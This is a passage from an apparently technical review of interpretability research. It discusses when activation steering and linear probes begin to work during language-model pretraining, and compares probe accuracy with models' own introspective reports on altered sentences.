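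Choosing a better direction may not be enough for tasks with right answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing one, including the plain difference between successful and unsuccessful answers and three directions obtained by further training. None consistently made the model right more often, although the tests were small. A push towards "blue" helps with every blue circle, but the correct answer changes from sum to sum, so a single push towards "correct" can't specify 57 for one and 83 for another. It can only help if it switches on a general procedure that the model has. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they raised Mistral's mathematics score by adding an internal state saved from solved examples, but they worked with a model that had already been trained.

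### When steering begins to work

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* measured how steering develops during training a year before Xun's paper, which describes this as previously unmeasured. The earlier study used a different kind of direction. The researchers took checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave each one a little training in following instructions. They then compared internal states for short scenes, such as someone cutting into a queue and someone receiving a compliment, and extracted the main direction in which those states differed.

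Adding the direction for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Directions for sadness, surprise and disgust started working later and had weaker effects. On four multiple-choice tests of reading and common sense, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

This result is more favorable to steering than Xun's, and the sharp onset resembles the one in the image networks. But the order is the opposite of what the image experiment predicts. For anger, at least, naive prompting worked earlier in training than steering did.

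The measurements are biased towards late checkpoints. ChatGPT rated the anger in each response against a steered response from the fully trained chat model, which counted as 10 out of 10. The researchers also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. An early model might have responded to a different strength, though it would have to respond well before 68% of training to reverse the order.

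Steering seems to work better when classes are more clearly separated. The researchers found this across CrystalCoder's checkpoints, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent correlation between simple measures of separation and steering success in several model families. This can be consistent with Xun's near-perfect probes, because AUROC stops rising once the two classes no longer overlap, even if the distance between them keeps growing. At step 1,000, the classes may therefore be separated enough for an AUROC of 0.99 but still too close together for steering to work.

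### A probe against the model's own report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with a probe's on the same question. They gave models nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the internal states for one of them, without changing the text. They then asked the models which sentence had been altered. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. On the same trials, they also tried to identify the sentence by applying a probe to the internal state at the position where the model was about to answer.

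| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe and the model both choose one sentence out of nine, so their scores are directly comparable, and the gap between them at the early checkpoint is nearly as large as it could be. But the probe's early success is weak evidence of what the model had learned, because the same probe scored 37.2% before any training, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. Attention carries a trace of the altered sentence to later positions even when the weights are random. In separate tests on random networks, a probe still detected a strong alteration 256 tokens after the end of the list, with 21.5% accuracy.

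The researchers put the information into the model themselves, so pretraining had to supply only the ability to answer a question about it. The probe received several hundred labelled examples that the model did not. An accurate probe therefore can't show whether the early checkpoint had a latent capability, just as a previous-token head in OLMo-2 could not show that the model could copy. One could test for the capability by putting solved examples in the checkpoint's prompt or fine-tuning it briefly.

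The size of the gap also depends on the layer at which the alteration is made. The table uses the first layer, which the researchers chose because the finished model's answers were most accurate there. With an alteration at layer 6, the finished model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, while the probe scored 83.1%. Researchers who had used only layer 6 might have concluded that the finished model also had an ability it could not express.

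If these early models are missing a link, it is at the output end, between a readable state and the answer, whereas in the image networks it was at the input end. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their further-trained versions and finds another problem at the output end. After further training, information about who had written a text stayed just as readable at the positions of the text, but in four of six model families it became harder to read at the position where the model answers, on at least one set of texts.

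### How far the results have been repeated

Probes succeed before models do in Billa's small transformers, in Pythia and in OLMo 3, which together range from 405,000 to 32 billion parameters. But the controls weaken this finding the most, because some of the readable information was there before training or came directly from the prompt.

The evidence on steering is more relevant but much more limited. Xun's 48 combinations come from only six pretraining runs, one for each size. Since onsets in Pythia can vary widely with the random start, the exact steps deserve little weight. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same order with smaller effects, but under the rules set in advance, a replication with fewer than three sizes counts only as "weak". The anger result comes from a single model.

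Public checkpoints can also be faulty. Xun found that one widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B files contained identical weights under different step numbers, which would make any ability seem unchanged between those steps. Xun used a verified copy instead.

The two steering studies reached different conclusions about whether steering works late in training, and the steering directions, strengths and tasks they used differ too much to say why. Neither found a period of training in which steering reliably produced a behaviour that prompting could not, and prompting produced anger earlier in training than steering did.
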